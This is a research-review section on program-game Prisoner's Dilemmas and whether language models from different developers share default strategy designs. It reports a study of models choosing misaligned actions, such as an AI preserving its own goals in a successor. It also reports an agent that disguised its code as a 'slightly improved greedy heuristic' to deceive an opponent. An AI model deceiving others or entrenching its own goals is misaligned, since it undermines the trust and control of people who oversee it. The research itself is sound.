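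Rapoport did not change Tit for Tat between the first and second tournaments. Knight (2021) reproduces the Fortran code from the second, in which a comment identifies the program as the same one used in the first. The decision takes one line, which returns the opponent's last move. Anyone who has heard of Tit for Tat can write it correctly from memory, which is not true of PrudentBot.

Tit for Tat is still famous, but newer strategies have outperformed it. *A new preprint* (Knight, 2025) describes a tournament of every strategy in a library of more than 250. Tit for Tat did not win, and the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a strategy by trial and error, had produced nearly all of the top fifteen.

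This decline hardly matters for coordination. Two players who both submit Tit for Tat cooperate in every round, however it ranks against 250 others, and each has good reason to think the other has heard of it. Unlike FairBot, Tit for Tat also has a record of people submitting it and doing well.

Even so, nobody entered plain Tit for Tat in the 2014 tournament, though six of the eleven programs used a modified version. The discussion beforehand shows why. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and a lone defection earned the defector 5, so a program that cooperated for 99 rounds and defected in the last would beat Tit for Tat by 302 points to 297. An entrant who expected others to make that change would do better to defect one round earlier, and so on. Tit for Tat was famous enough for entrants to build on, but with a prize at stake, they also expected each other to depart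 from it.

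## From training text to shared defaults in language models

A designer who gives the job to a language model doesn't need to have heard of Tit for Tat or FairBot, because the model's training text may have covered both. If a second designer does the same with another company's model, the two programs could match without either designer planning it. For a particular design, this requires four things:

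1. The design appears often enough in the training corpus.
2. The model learns it well enough to write it when someone asks for it by name.
3. The model produces it as a default, when the request leaves the choice open.
4. The other developer's model has the same default.

A model can know a design without choosing it. For example, it might explain FairBot correctly but still write a different program when a user asks for "a good program for this game".

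Suppose a model has an 80% chance of having learned a design, and a model that has learned it writes it half the time. Two models with unrelated training text would both write it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If they shared a corpus, so that either both had learned the design or neither had, the figure would rise only to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%, because each model still generates its answer separately. If a model that had learned the design wrote it 95% of the time, the figures would be 58% without a shared corpus and 72% with one. Sharing a corpus therefore adds about 14 percentage points when the default is strong, compared with 4 when it is weaker.

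### What a model knows about a small field

Models are more accurate on topics that more people have written about. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from narrow ones with fewer than 50 published works to broad ones with millions. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details, and scored it from 0 (invented) to 1 (fully correct).

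Scores rose with both the number of works on the topic and the size of the model. These two factors explained 60% of the variation in scores across 16 models from four families. In a simple straight-line fit, ten times as many works raised the score by about 0.08. Within Meta's Llama family, a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher. By these estimates, making a model ten times larger raises the score about as much as having 600 times as many works on the topic.

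The number of scholarly works on a topic is only a proxy for how often the topic appears in a training corpus. Researchers can measure frequency more directly with OLMo, a model family whose training text is public. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often individual facts appeared in that text with how reliably OLMo recalled them at six stages of training. Frequency strongly predicted recall, and the relationship appeared early in training.

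Program games are a small field, so the literature on them is probably near the bottom of the range that Smith and colleagues tested. Small models may therefore have learned little about PrudentBot or CIMCIC, while the largest may have learned both. But recalling a design is easier in one respect than recalling a reference, because a reference with the wrong year is wrong, while a model that can't name the inventor of FairBot could still write the program. Cooperate with Copies is so simple that a model could derive it without having learned it.

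### What models choose when nobody specifies

Programming offers good evidence on defaults, because most tasks allow several tools and users often don't name one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from six developers 525 Python tasks that required an external library (a package of ready-made code). Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

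All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, although thousands are in wide use. Habit seems to explain part of this. The reference solutions for 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, but the models used it in 192 of them. They never used Polars, a newer alternative to pandas that was gaining popularity about twice as fast.

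The models also defaulted to Python when they could choose the language. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly, and asked each model for the initial code 100 times. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work.

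The researchers then asked the same models to list the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases, and some models left Python off the list. Asking a model which program-game design it considers best may therefore be a poor way to predict which one it will write.

Each model can have a strong default that other models don't share. For the database project, all eight models used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of responses, so nearly any two responses would have matched. For a web server that handles many requests at once, five models mostly used JavaScript, two used Python and one used Go. Several models chose the same language almost every time, but only 11 of the 28 possible pairs of models had the same most common choice. Testing one model many times would have revealed a clear default in both projects,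 but not whether other models shared it.

Corpus frequency doesn't fully explain these defaults either. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code, Python didn't have the most contributors until 2024. Twist and colleagues therefore suspect that model developers include extra Python in their corpora or encourage it in later training. Likewise, a design could be common in the literature and still not become the default, and the default could arise for reasons that have little to do with the literature.

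### Text about what AI systems do

Unlike a software library, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma determines how its owner treats somebody else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI behaviour in the training text change how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a mid-sized model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, changing only the text about AI.

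Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the people responsible for the AI would want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or preserve the AI's own. The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned action. The researchers had written training documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

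| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. This is the closest evidence that describing a choice in training text can make a model more likely to make that choice, rather than just know about it. Models trained on many accounts of AI systems that submitted FairBot and did well might be more inclined to submit FairBot.

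The number of documents matters, though. The researchers added about 2,800 documents for each question in the first set, and the added text made up about 1% of the corpus. The literature on FairBot is a far smaller share of training text. It also consists mostly of proofs about what programs would do if somebody submitted them, whereas the added documents described an AI making the choice and explained why. And the models picked one of two printed answers, which is much easier than writing a program from scratch.

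### How much text developers share

Outsiders can't directly measure how much different companies' training corpora overlap, because the companies rarely disclose exactly what is in them. Twist and colleagues point to strong evidence that code corpora draw heavily on GitHub archives. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of many models and suggested that developers may share data pipelines. They offered this only as a possible explanation, since most companies keep their training details private.

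Training data is easier to see in open research projects. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of general web text from a public dataset called DCLM. For later training, they used conversations that the makers of OLMo had published. Any developer could download the same data.

Models can also learn from each other's output. Tice and colleagues used six models from five organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to generate their nearly 15 million added documents. A habit of one model could spread this way to another whose developers had never seen the original source. Jiang and colleagues list such synthetic text as another possible reason models give similar answers.

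Papers about program games and some of the code are freely available online, so several companies could easily have collected the same copies. But companies also filter what they collect. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the documents in their main corpus. A similar filter might remove much of the literature on program games, since many of its authors discuss AI. Two companies could therefore start from the same web pages and train models that differ in this area.

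### Later training can strengthen a default or replace it

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Its developers normally then train it on example conversations. After that, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

Training on human preferences can strengthen a model's existing habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang and co-authors that people who compare answers tend to favour the one the base model was already more likely to give, even when both are equally correct. Training on those judgments would push a model further towards the conventional answer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in the Llama and Qwen families. Larger base models gave more varied answers than smaller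 ones, but after later training the larger models gave less varied answers.

Later training can also introduce a new default. Stories written by language models tend to reuse the same names, settings and professions. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced these to the preference data, not the original corpus. A name's frequency in the corpus would then have been a poor guide to what the model wrote.

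*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* showed that later training on examples can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their added documents weakened but survived later training. After that training, when a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with documents about well-behaved AI. But later training reversed the effect of documents about misaligned AI. The version with those documents had been the worst of the four, and it now did better than the version trained on ordinary text.

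Stronger defaults make two models more likely to match if they have the same favourite design, and less likely if their favourites differ. Suppose each model writes one of two designs, and writes its favourite 55% of the time. The models match 50.5% of the time if they have the same favourite and 49.5% if they don't. If later training made both models write only their favourite, the first figure would rise to 100% and the second would fall to 0%.

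Training on preferences may have little direct influence on program games, because few of the people who compare answers will have seen a question about them. It could still have an indirect effect, since a model that has learned to give short, familiar answers in general may also choose a short, familiar program.

### How alike different models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were. They used software to turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

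The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues named this convergence the "Artificial Hivemind".

These averages are hard to interpret because two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed this threshold two to three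 times as often, so some real similarity remains, but less than one would infer from the raw numbers.

For coordination, it is more useful to know whether two answers contain the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this for one of the original paper's main examples by asking 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. A language model then labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, so two answers picked at random would both include it in about 65% of cases. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

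Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 23 open models in 13 languages, using prompts that at least three people had already answered. Different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for different people's. Repeated answers from a single model scored 0.857. For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were.

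The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. When the researchers cut every text to 500 characters and repeated their comparison between people and a single model, the gap barely changed. They didn't report the same check for pairs of different models.

Models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the observed rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

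Models from the same company agreed more often on errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, models from different developers may share more defaults. However, models may agree on some wrong answers because those answers are tempting, to people as well as models. Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison has no human baseline, so it can't show how much of the agreement comes from the way models are trained.

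In all these studies, the models simply answered questions. Nobody told them that they would gain by giving the same answer as somebody else.

### A direct test of coordination

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 questions from research that Nicholas Bardsley and co-authors published in 2010. Bardsley's team had put 14 questions to people in Amsterdam and 14 to people in Nottingham. Each question lists several options, such as five different times of the week. The models answered under the pick, guess and coordinate instructions familiar from experiments with people. For guess and coordinate, the prompt said that the partner was another language model.

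Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. The main results cover seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and OpenAI GPT-oss families. Most date from 2024, so they are well behind today's best models.

The researchers measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample are the same. If n is the number of answers and m_j is the number that chose option j, the index is

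CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options.

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and the options receive 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 votes. The first option gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of players whose choices match, the second gives 2 × 1 = 2, and the others give none. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in all, so the index is 32/90, or about 0.36.

Questions with more options are harder to match on, so the researchers multiply the index by the number of options. Here that gives 5 × 0.36, or about 1.8. With five options, this normalised index is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone chooses the same option. The table shows its average for people and for two model families.

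| Questions | Who answered | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Three Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Three Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Two Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People who were only picking an option matched little more often than chance, but they matched much more often when they were trying to coordinate. The models already agreed when they were only picking, and the instruction to coordinate added little. In Nottingham, that instruction raised the score by 0.98 for people, 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. It therefore seems that the models agreed mostly because they shared defaults, while people agreed mostly by thinking about each other. Models that rely on defaults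 may fail to find a new focal point when their defaults differ.

The scores for a family also include each model's agreement with itself. The Qwen figures combine 90 answers from each of two models, so about half of the pairs the index counts come from the same model. For Llama the share is about a third. Two designers who use different companies' models would have no such pairs.

When the researchers pooled all seven models, agreement fell. The mixed group was still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Aharon and colleagues conclude that using models from one family substantially improves coordination.

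### Saturday night, Florida and the year 2000

The largest gaps came from questions that depend on shared culture. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

The options in another question were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Most people who were trying to match chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. They scored slightly higher, 2.80, when told only to pick an option.

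Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000. Models frequently chose 1979, because it is the only prime number in the list. 1979 would be a good focal point if every player noticed that it is the only prime, but most people wouldn't.

The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. The higher settings didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list, although the order was random. Models often wrote that they chose it because another language model would probably do the same. Choosing the first option works well if both players see the same list, but two designers who write programs have no such list.

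The most effective change was a cultural prompt that placed the model in Nottingham or Amsterdam and told it to choose with a person from that city in mind. On the question about times of the week, the models' score rose to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly all of them chose Saturday night. Across the Nottingham questions, the coordination score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen. Across the Amsterdam questions, it rose from 2.24 to 2.59 for Llama and from 1.92 to 2.80 for Qwen. When the models were trying to match, the prompt also replaced their partner with a human, so part of the gain may come from that change.

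A prompt can also help models match on an answer that most people wouldn't choose. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The prompt about culture didn't help the models, but when a different prompt advised them to choose the option least like the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They scored 2.86 on the index, almost the same as the people's 2.88. The index measures only whether players in a group agree with each other, so two groups can score equally well and still fail to match each other.

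Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing human answers with answers from the larger GPT-oss model. When players were trying to match on the Nottingham questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone. With the prompt about culture, the difference was 0.49. A human designer who expects to face a language model should therefore not assume that the model will choose the option that seems obvious to people.

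They also tried a game in which two players with partly conflicting interests divide disks on a board without talking. Both lose points whenever they assign a disk to different players. Pairs of people earned a combined 51 points on average. When GPT-oss played one side against recorded human choices, the total was about 61. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearest player earned 66 or more. The layout of the board gives players a way to divide the disks, whereas nothing favours either division in the two-division game earlier in this report.

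### When two models find different things salient

Aharon and colleagues also give a short theoretical argument about when players share a focal point. They describe each player's sense of what stands out with a salience function, which scores every equilibrium. The player chooses the one with the highest score.

If both players have the same scoring function, they choose the same equilibrium, as long as there is no tie for first place. If their functions differ, they may fail to match. Suppose there are two equilibria, and player 1 scores them 9 and 1 while player 2 scores them 1 and 9. Each player has an obvious choice, but player 1 chooses the first equilibrium and player 2 chooses the second. Reasoning better about their own scores wouldn't help, because the other player's scores are different.

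The example shows that players with different functions may lack a common focal point, but they can still have one. Aharon and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, only one option may be unique, like the single house on Schelling's map of crossroads. Players can then both choose the house even if they disagree about how prominent crossroads are. Second, several options may be unique, but both players rank the same one first. For example, on a map with one house and one bridge, both players might find the house more prominent.

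FairBot, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot are each unique in some way, so models would need a common ranking to choose the same one. A model trained on many papers about Löb's theorem might rank proof-based FairBot first, while one trained on more programming tutorials might rank a simulator first. That difference is harmless because the two designs cooperate with each other. A difference would matter if only one model ranked Cooperate with Copies first, or if both did but chose different source code for it.

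### From everyday questions to program designs

Models' agreement about Saturday night, rivers and NumPy may not carry over to program games. Those three topics appear constantly in ordinary text, so any large corpus will contain them in similar proportions. A rarely discussed program design might appear in only a few hundred documents, so small differences in what two companies collected or filtered out could decide whether their models learned it.

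The coordination questions also listed a few options. With five options, random choices match 20% of the time. A designer who asks for a program gives the model no list, so the model must recall or invent options before choosing one. The experiments on libraries and metaphors are closer to this situation, but they concern tasks that appear many times in training text.

A match in general terms may also be too weak. Most researchers would count two models as agreeing if both compared time to a river, even in completely different sentences. That kind of match would be enough for two working FairBots, but not for Cooperate with Copies.

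Only a few papers explain how to make a simulator stop by having it cooperate with a small probability, ε. This is an advantage, because two models that have learned this design probably learned it from the same papers or from text based on them. The models could still choose different values of ε, but their programs would cooperate anyway.

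## What language models write when asked for a strategy or program

A few studies have had language models write strategies for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, or judge strategies that others wrote. The most detailed evidence on programs comes from Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used it to run pairs of agents. The agents wrote Python programs that could read each other's code.

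### Ten runs with Kimi K2

Each run had ten stages. In every stage both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds against each other. Each program received both players' earlier moves, its own code and the opponent's code. Each agent described its strategy in English and then turned the description into Python. From the second stage on, it could also study its opponent's program from the previous stage.

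The agents played two games, a Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. The Prisoner's Dilemma gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so a cooperative player leaves those coins alone.

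Each agent had one of three goals. Some aimed only to maximise their score, some aimed to do so while cooperating as much as possible, and some could deceive the opponent where that helped. The three goals gave six kinds of pairing.

The researchers measured how much a program used the opponent's code by tracing where that information went inside the program. In both games, use of the code was highest in the first stage and then dropped sharply. The agents still reacted to each other. GPT-4o, which classified the later programs, judged only 9.9% of them unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Instead of having their programs analyze the opponent's code, the agents now mostly analyzed it themselves between stages.

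The Prisoner's Dilemma programs also became simpler from stage to stage, as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain that simple reciprocal strategies are nearly optimal in this game and hard to exploit. They fall slightly short of optimal because the agents knew that a match lasted ten rounds, so a program could earn slightly more by defecting in the last round, as in the 2014 tournament.

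Coin Game programs grew more complex until the last stage, when their complexity declined slightly. They had to keep track of positions, coins and the opponent's likely path.

### Habit or good play

Tit for Tat is famous, so Kimi K2 may have reproduced it from its training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that literature on strategies in the training data may have affected the code their agents produced. Comparing the two games does not isolate this effect, because only the Prisoner's Dilemma has a well-known strategy, but the Coin Game also needs longer programs. The Coin Game code might have grown more complex even if the training data had contained a famous solution.

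Tit for Tat also earns well, and the agents had up to ten attempts, so they could have converged on it by trial and error. They could also converge by copying, since agents with the cooperative goal sometimes reused core logic from their opponent's last program. Two designers who each submit one program without talking can't learn from repeated attempts or copy each other.

The first-stage programs are therefore the better guide to what independent designers would get from a model, and they used the opponent's code most. The researchers' score measures how much a program uses that code, not what it uses it for, so a program that compares the two texts could score the same as one that looks for suspicious words. Ten runs of six pairings should have produced 120 first-stage programs for each game, and somebody could still sort them by design.

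The instructions would have influenced such a count. They suggested parsing the opponent's code, gave each program access to its own text and ruled out importing other software. Under these rules, Cooperate with Copies takes a line or two, while a search for proofs would require writing a theorem prover from scratch. If no agent wrote proof-based FairBot, we would therefore learn little about whether it is salient to Kimi K2.

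One agent did come up with simulation by itself, but not in order to cooperate. It had the deceptive goal in the Coin Game, and its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. The agent's program worked out the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result for the agent. The agent wrote that it planned to reuse the opponent's helper functions so that its code would look familiar, and to describe the look-ahead in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

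### Recognising a program without its name

A trick like that would fool a model that relied on names and comments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how much models depend on them, using 239 strategies from a public library of Prisoner's Dilemma programs. The model read a strategy's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates.

The researchers used three versions of each program. One was the original, and another had no comments and a meaningless label in place of the strategy's name. In the last version, random strings replaced the names of all variables and functions too. These are some of the accuracies:

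| Model | Original code | Strategy name and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Removing the strategy's name made almost no difference. Scrambling everything lowered the stronger models' scores by a few points at most, and the small Qwen model's by nearly ten, though traces of the original name survived in about 2% of the scrambled programs. The models must have relied mostly on the structure of the code. All of them are now well behind the best available models.

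A model can work out what a program does without recognising its design. Tit for Tat and CooperateBot both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the correct answer is "yes" for both, although only Tit for Tat punishes defection. A model may also have seen the library during training and remember a program's structure even after its names are removed. The models did worse on the 85 strategies that involve chance, which could matter for ε-grounded FairBot.

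Still, the result suggests that the confusing names in the literature needn't cause trouble once a model can read the other program, since it could recognise a simulator whatever the author called it. Names matter more when the model is choosing its own program, because it has no opposing code to read and can only guess what the other side will submit.

### Asking for programs that look for a likeness

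Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried to get around the brittleness of Cooperate with Copies by asking DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. In each of ten trials, two agents wrote their programs separately, and the programs played 20 rounds.

The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Both cooperated in 153 of the 190 rounds that were followed by another round. After those 153 rounds, the programs cooperated in 305 of their 306 next moves, counting each player's move separately.

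It is hard to say how much the similarity check contributed. The prompt listed features to look for in the opponent's code, recommended cooperating at first and suggested Tit for Tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and just played Tit for Tat would have cooperated in every round. The experiment shows that two copies of one model can follow the same hints and write compatible programs, but it wasn't designed to test what the model would write without those hints.

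### Strategies in plain English

Glass's preprint uses short documents instead of code as strategies. In the game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes everything. Each player can read the other's document, and a language model decides what the dictator's document implies for that recipient.

Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so 30 units are worth 3.43 points and 60 are worth 4.11. Every pair plays twice, with each player as dictator once. Each player gets 6.87 points if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the sharer gets 3.43 and the taker gets 7.54. These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

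Nine strategies took part. The last column counts the other strategies with which each one reached mutual sharing:

| Strategy | Rule | Mutual sharing with |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | 7 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that aim to cooperate | 6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient's strategy would share with each other | 6 |
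| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate and don't subsidise those that won't | 5 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | 4 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a non-trivial way | 4 |
| Generous | Always share | 4 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from those that are generous to them | 2 |
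| Selfish | Always take | 0 |

Of the 36 pairings between different strategies, 19 ended in mutual sharing. Cooperation coalition reached mutual sharing with only two other strategies but finished a close second to Mirror on points, because it took from several strategies that shared with it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, including those where a strategy met its own copy. Glass then had two other models make the same decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original on 79 (97.5%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 78 (96.3%), and the two agreed with each other on 93.8%. Some of this agreement was easy because Generous and Selfish need no interpretation, but without their 18 decisions the three figures are still between 92% and 97%.

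Models from two companies thus interpreted the same strategies in nearly the same way. Mirror shares if the other player would, so when two copies meet, the rule is equally consistent with mutual sharing and mutual taking. Löb's theorem shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate. Mirror's text contains nothing comparable to determine the outcome, yet all three models predicted that its copies would share.

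Glass prints the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in a related case, where it had to predict how a population of Mirrors would behave. It argued that Mirrors would cooperate because two tit-for-tat strategies cooperate when they meet. Here a well-known precedent appears to settle a choice that the rules leave open, as a focal point should. But a model's written reasoning isn't always what drives its answer, and the model was interpreting someone else's strategy rather than choosing its own. Glass defends that interpretation as what Mirror's author probably intended.

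None of this shows which strategies models write. Glass announced the game on the forum LessWrong and invited readers to submit strategies. The paper mentions a wider pool that also includes strategies elicited from AI models, but it doesn't identify which of the nine, if any, came from a model.

### Two cooperative norms that punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry share with cooperators and take from Selfish. Only Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, on the grounds that unconditional sharing keeps selfish strategies profitable. Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Each gets 4.11 points instead of 6.87, although both authors wanted to reward cooperation.

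Simpler programs might avoid this trouble. The four tolerant designs in the compatibility theorem all cooperate with one another, and only PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third party. Adding more refined moral judgements to a program may make it less compatible with others.

Glass also modelled a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. He ran the model from 2,000 random mixtures of the nine strategies, with strong pressure towards the higher earners. In 79.6% of cases, the population ended up divided almost equally between Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry survived along with Mirror, Generous and two other strategies, and Cooperation coalition almost disappeared. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shared, and total welfare differed by only 0.3% between them.

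The starting shares of the two rival norms predicted the outcome 91% of the time. Chivalry's side won if Chivalry's starting share was at least roughly 10% of the population plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's share. If Cooperation coalition started at 10%, Chivalry needed about 23%.

Prominence could have its effect through the starting mixture, which Glass suggests reading as what authors believe, before submitting anything, about the strategies they will meet. A norm that models write by default would start with a larger share, and that could decide which norm survives. But the effect isn't very robust. When about 11% of authors cared only about total welfare and the rest only about their own payoff, Chivalry's outcome disappeared and the population reached the other outcome from every starting mixture.

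### Models that vote on a rule

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four developers against each other: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in every possible combination. Each was told to maximise its own points.

When the models played once and simply chose a move, they nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The figures below are averages over all the models and games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

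| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with a detailed record of past behaviour | 0.23 |
| Changing partners, with a simpler record | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator who moves for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

The mediator comes closest to a program game. It follows a public rule, such as "cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did". Each model proposed a rule, the models voted, and each then decided whether to delegate its move to a mediator that followed the winning rule.

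Because the vote puts every model under the same rule, five models can propose five different rules and still cooperate. This helps parties who can arrange a vote, but not designers who must each submit a program without any contact.

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to search the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Following social norms and making one's own strategy easy for others to read almost never came up. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody had asked the models to match another player's choice. But if a model's reasoning never covers whether its program is easy to read, it could write a clever program that other programs fail to recognise as cooperative.

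The researchers also included a Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone does badly. Anyone can identify the best equilibrium from the payoffs, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find it or play it. Models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues think this could be because the game is simple or overrepresented in the training corpus.

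### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports which designs models from different developers write when the request leaves the choice open. An experiment could find out as follows:

1. Describe a single Prisoner's Dilemma with its payoffs, explain that each program reads the other's code, and ask for a program that does well for its owner. Don't name any design.
2. Collect 100 programs from each of five developers' models, with a fresh conversation for each program.
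3. Repeat this with one added sentence, which explains that another company's model has received the same request and that the two programs will meet.
4. Sort the programs by design.
5. Play every program against every program from the other developers.

Comparing the first request with the one that has the added sentence would separate defaults from attempts to coordinate. On everyday questions, models agreed almost as much when they were only picking as when they were trying to match, but the result may be different for program designs. Asking for each design by name would also help, because if a model can't write a working PrudentBot on request, we can't infer anything about salience from its failure to choose PrudentBot.

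The organisers would have to choose carefully which tools to give the programs. If programs can't run the opponent's code, nobody can submit ε-grounded FairBot, and if they get a ready-made simulator, most will probably use it, as in the 2014 tournament. The organisers would also have to decide whether a program may consult a language model during play. Glass expects a practical entrant to send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on the agent's summary. He cites Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner as having studied such a design, but in their experiments the agents read code only between stages, and the programs had no model to consult.

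Sorting could start from behaviour. Four test opponents would distinguish most of the published designs:

| Design | CooperateBot | DefectBot | An exact copy | A reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with Copies | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Proof-based FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
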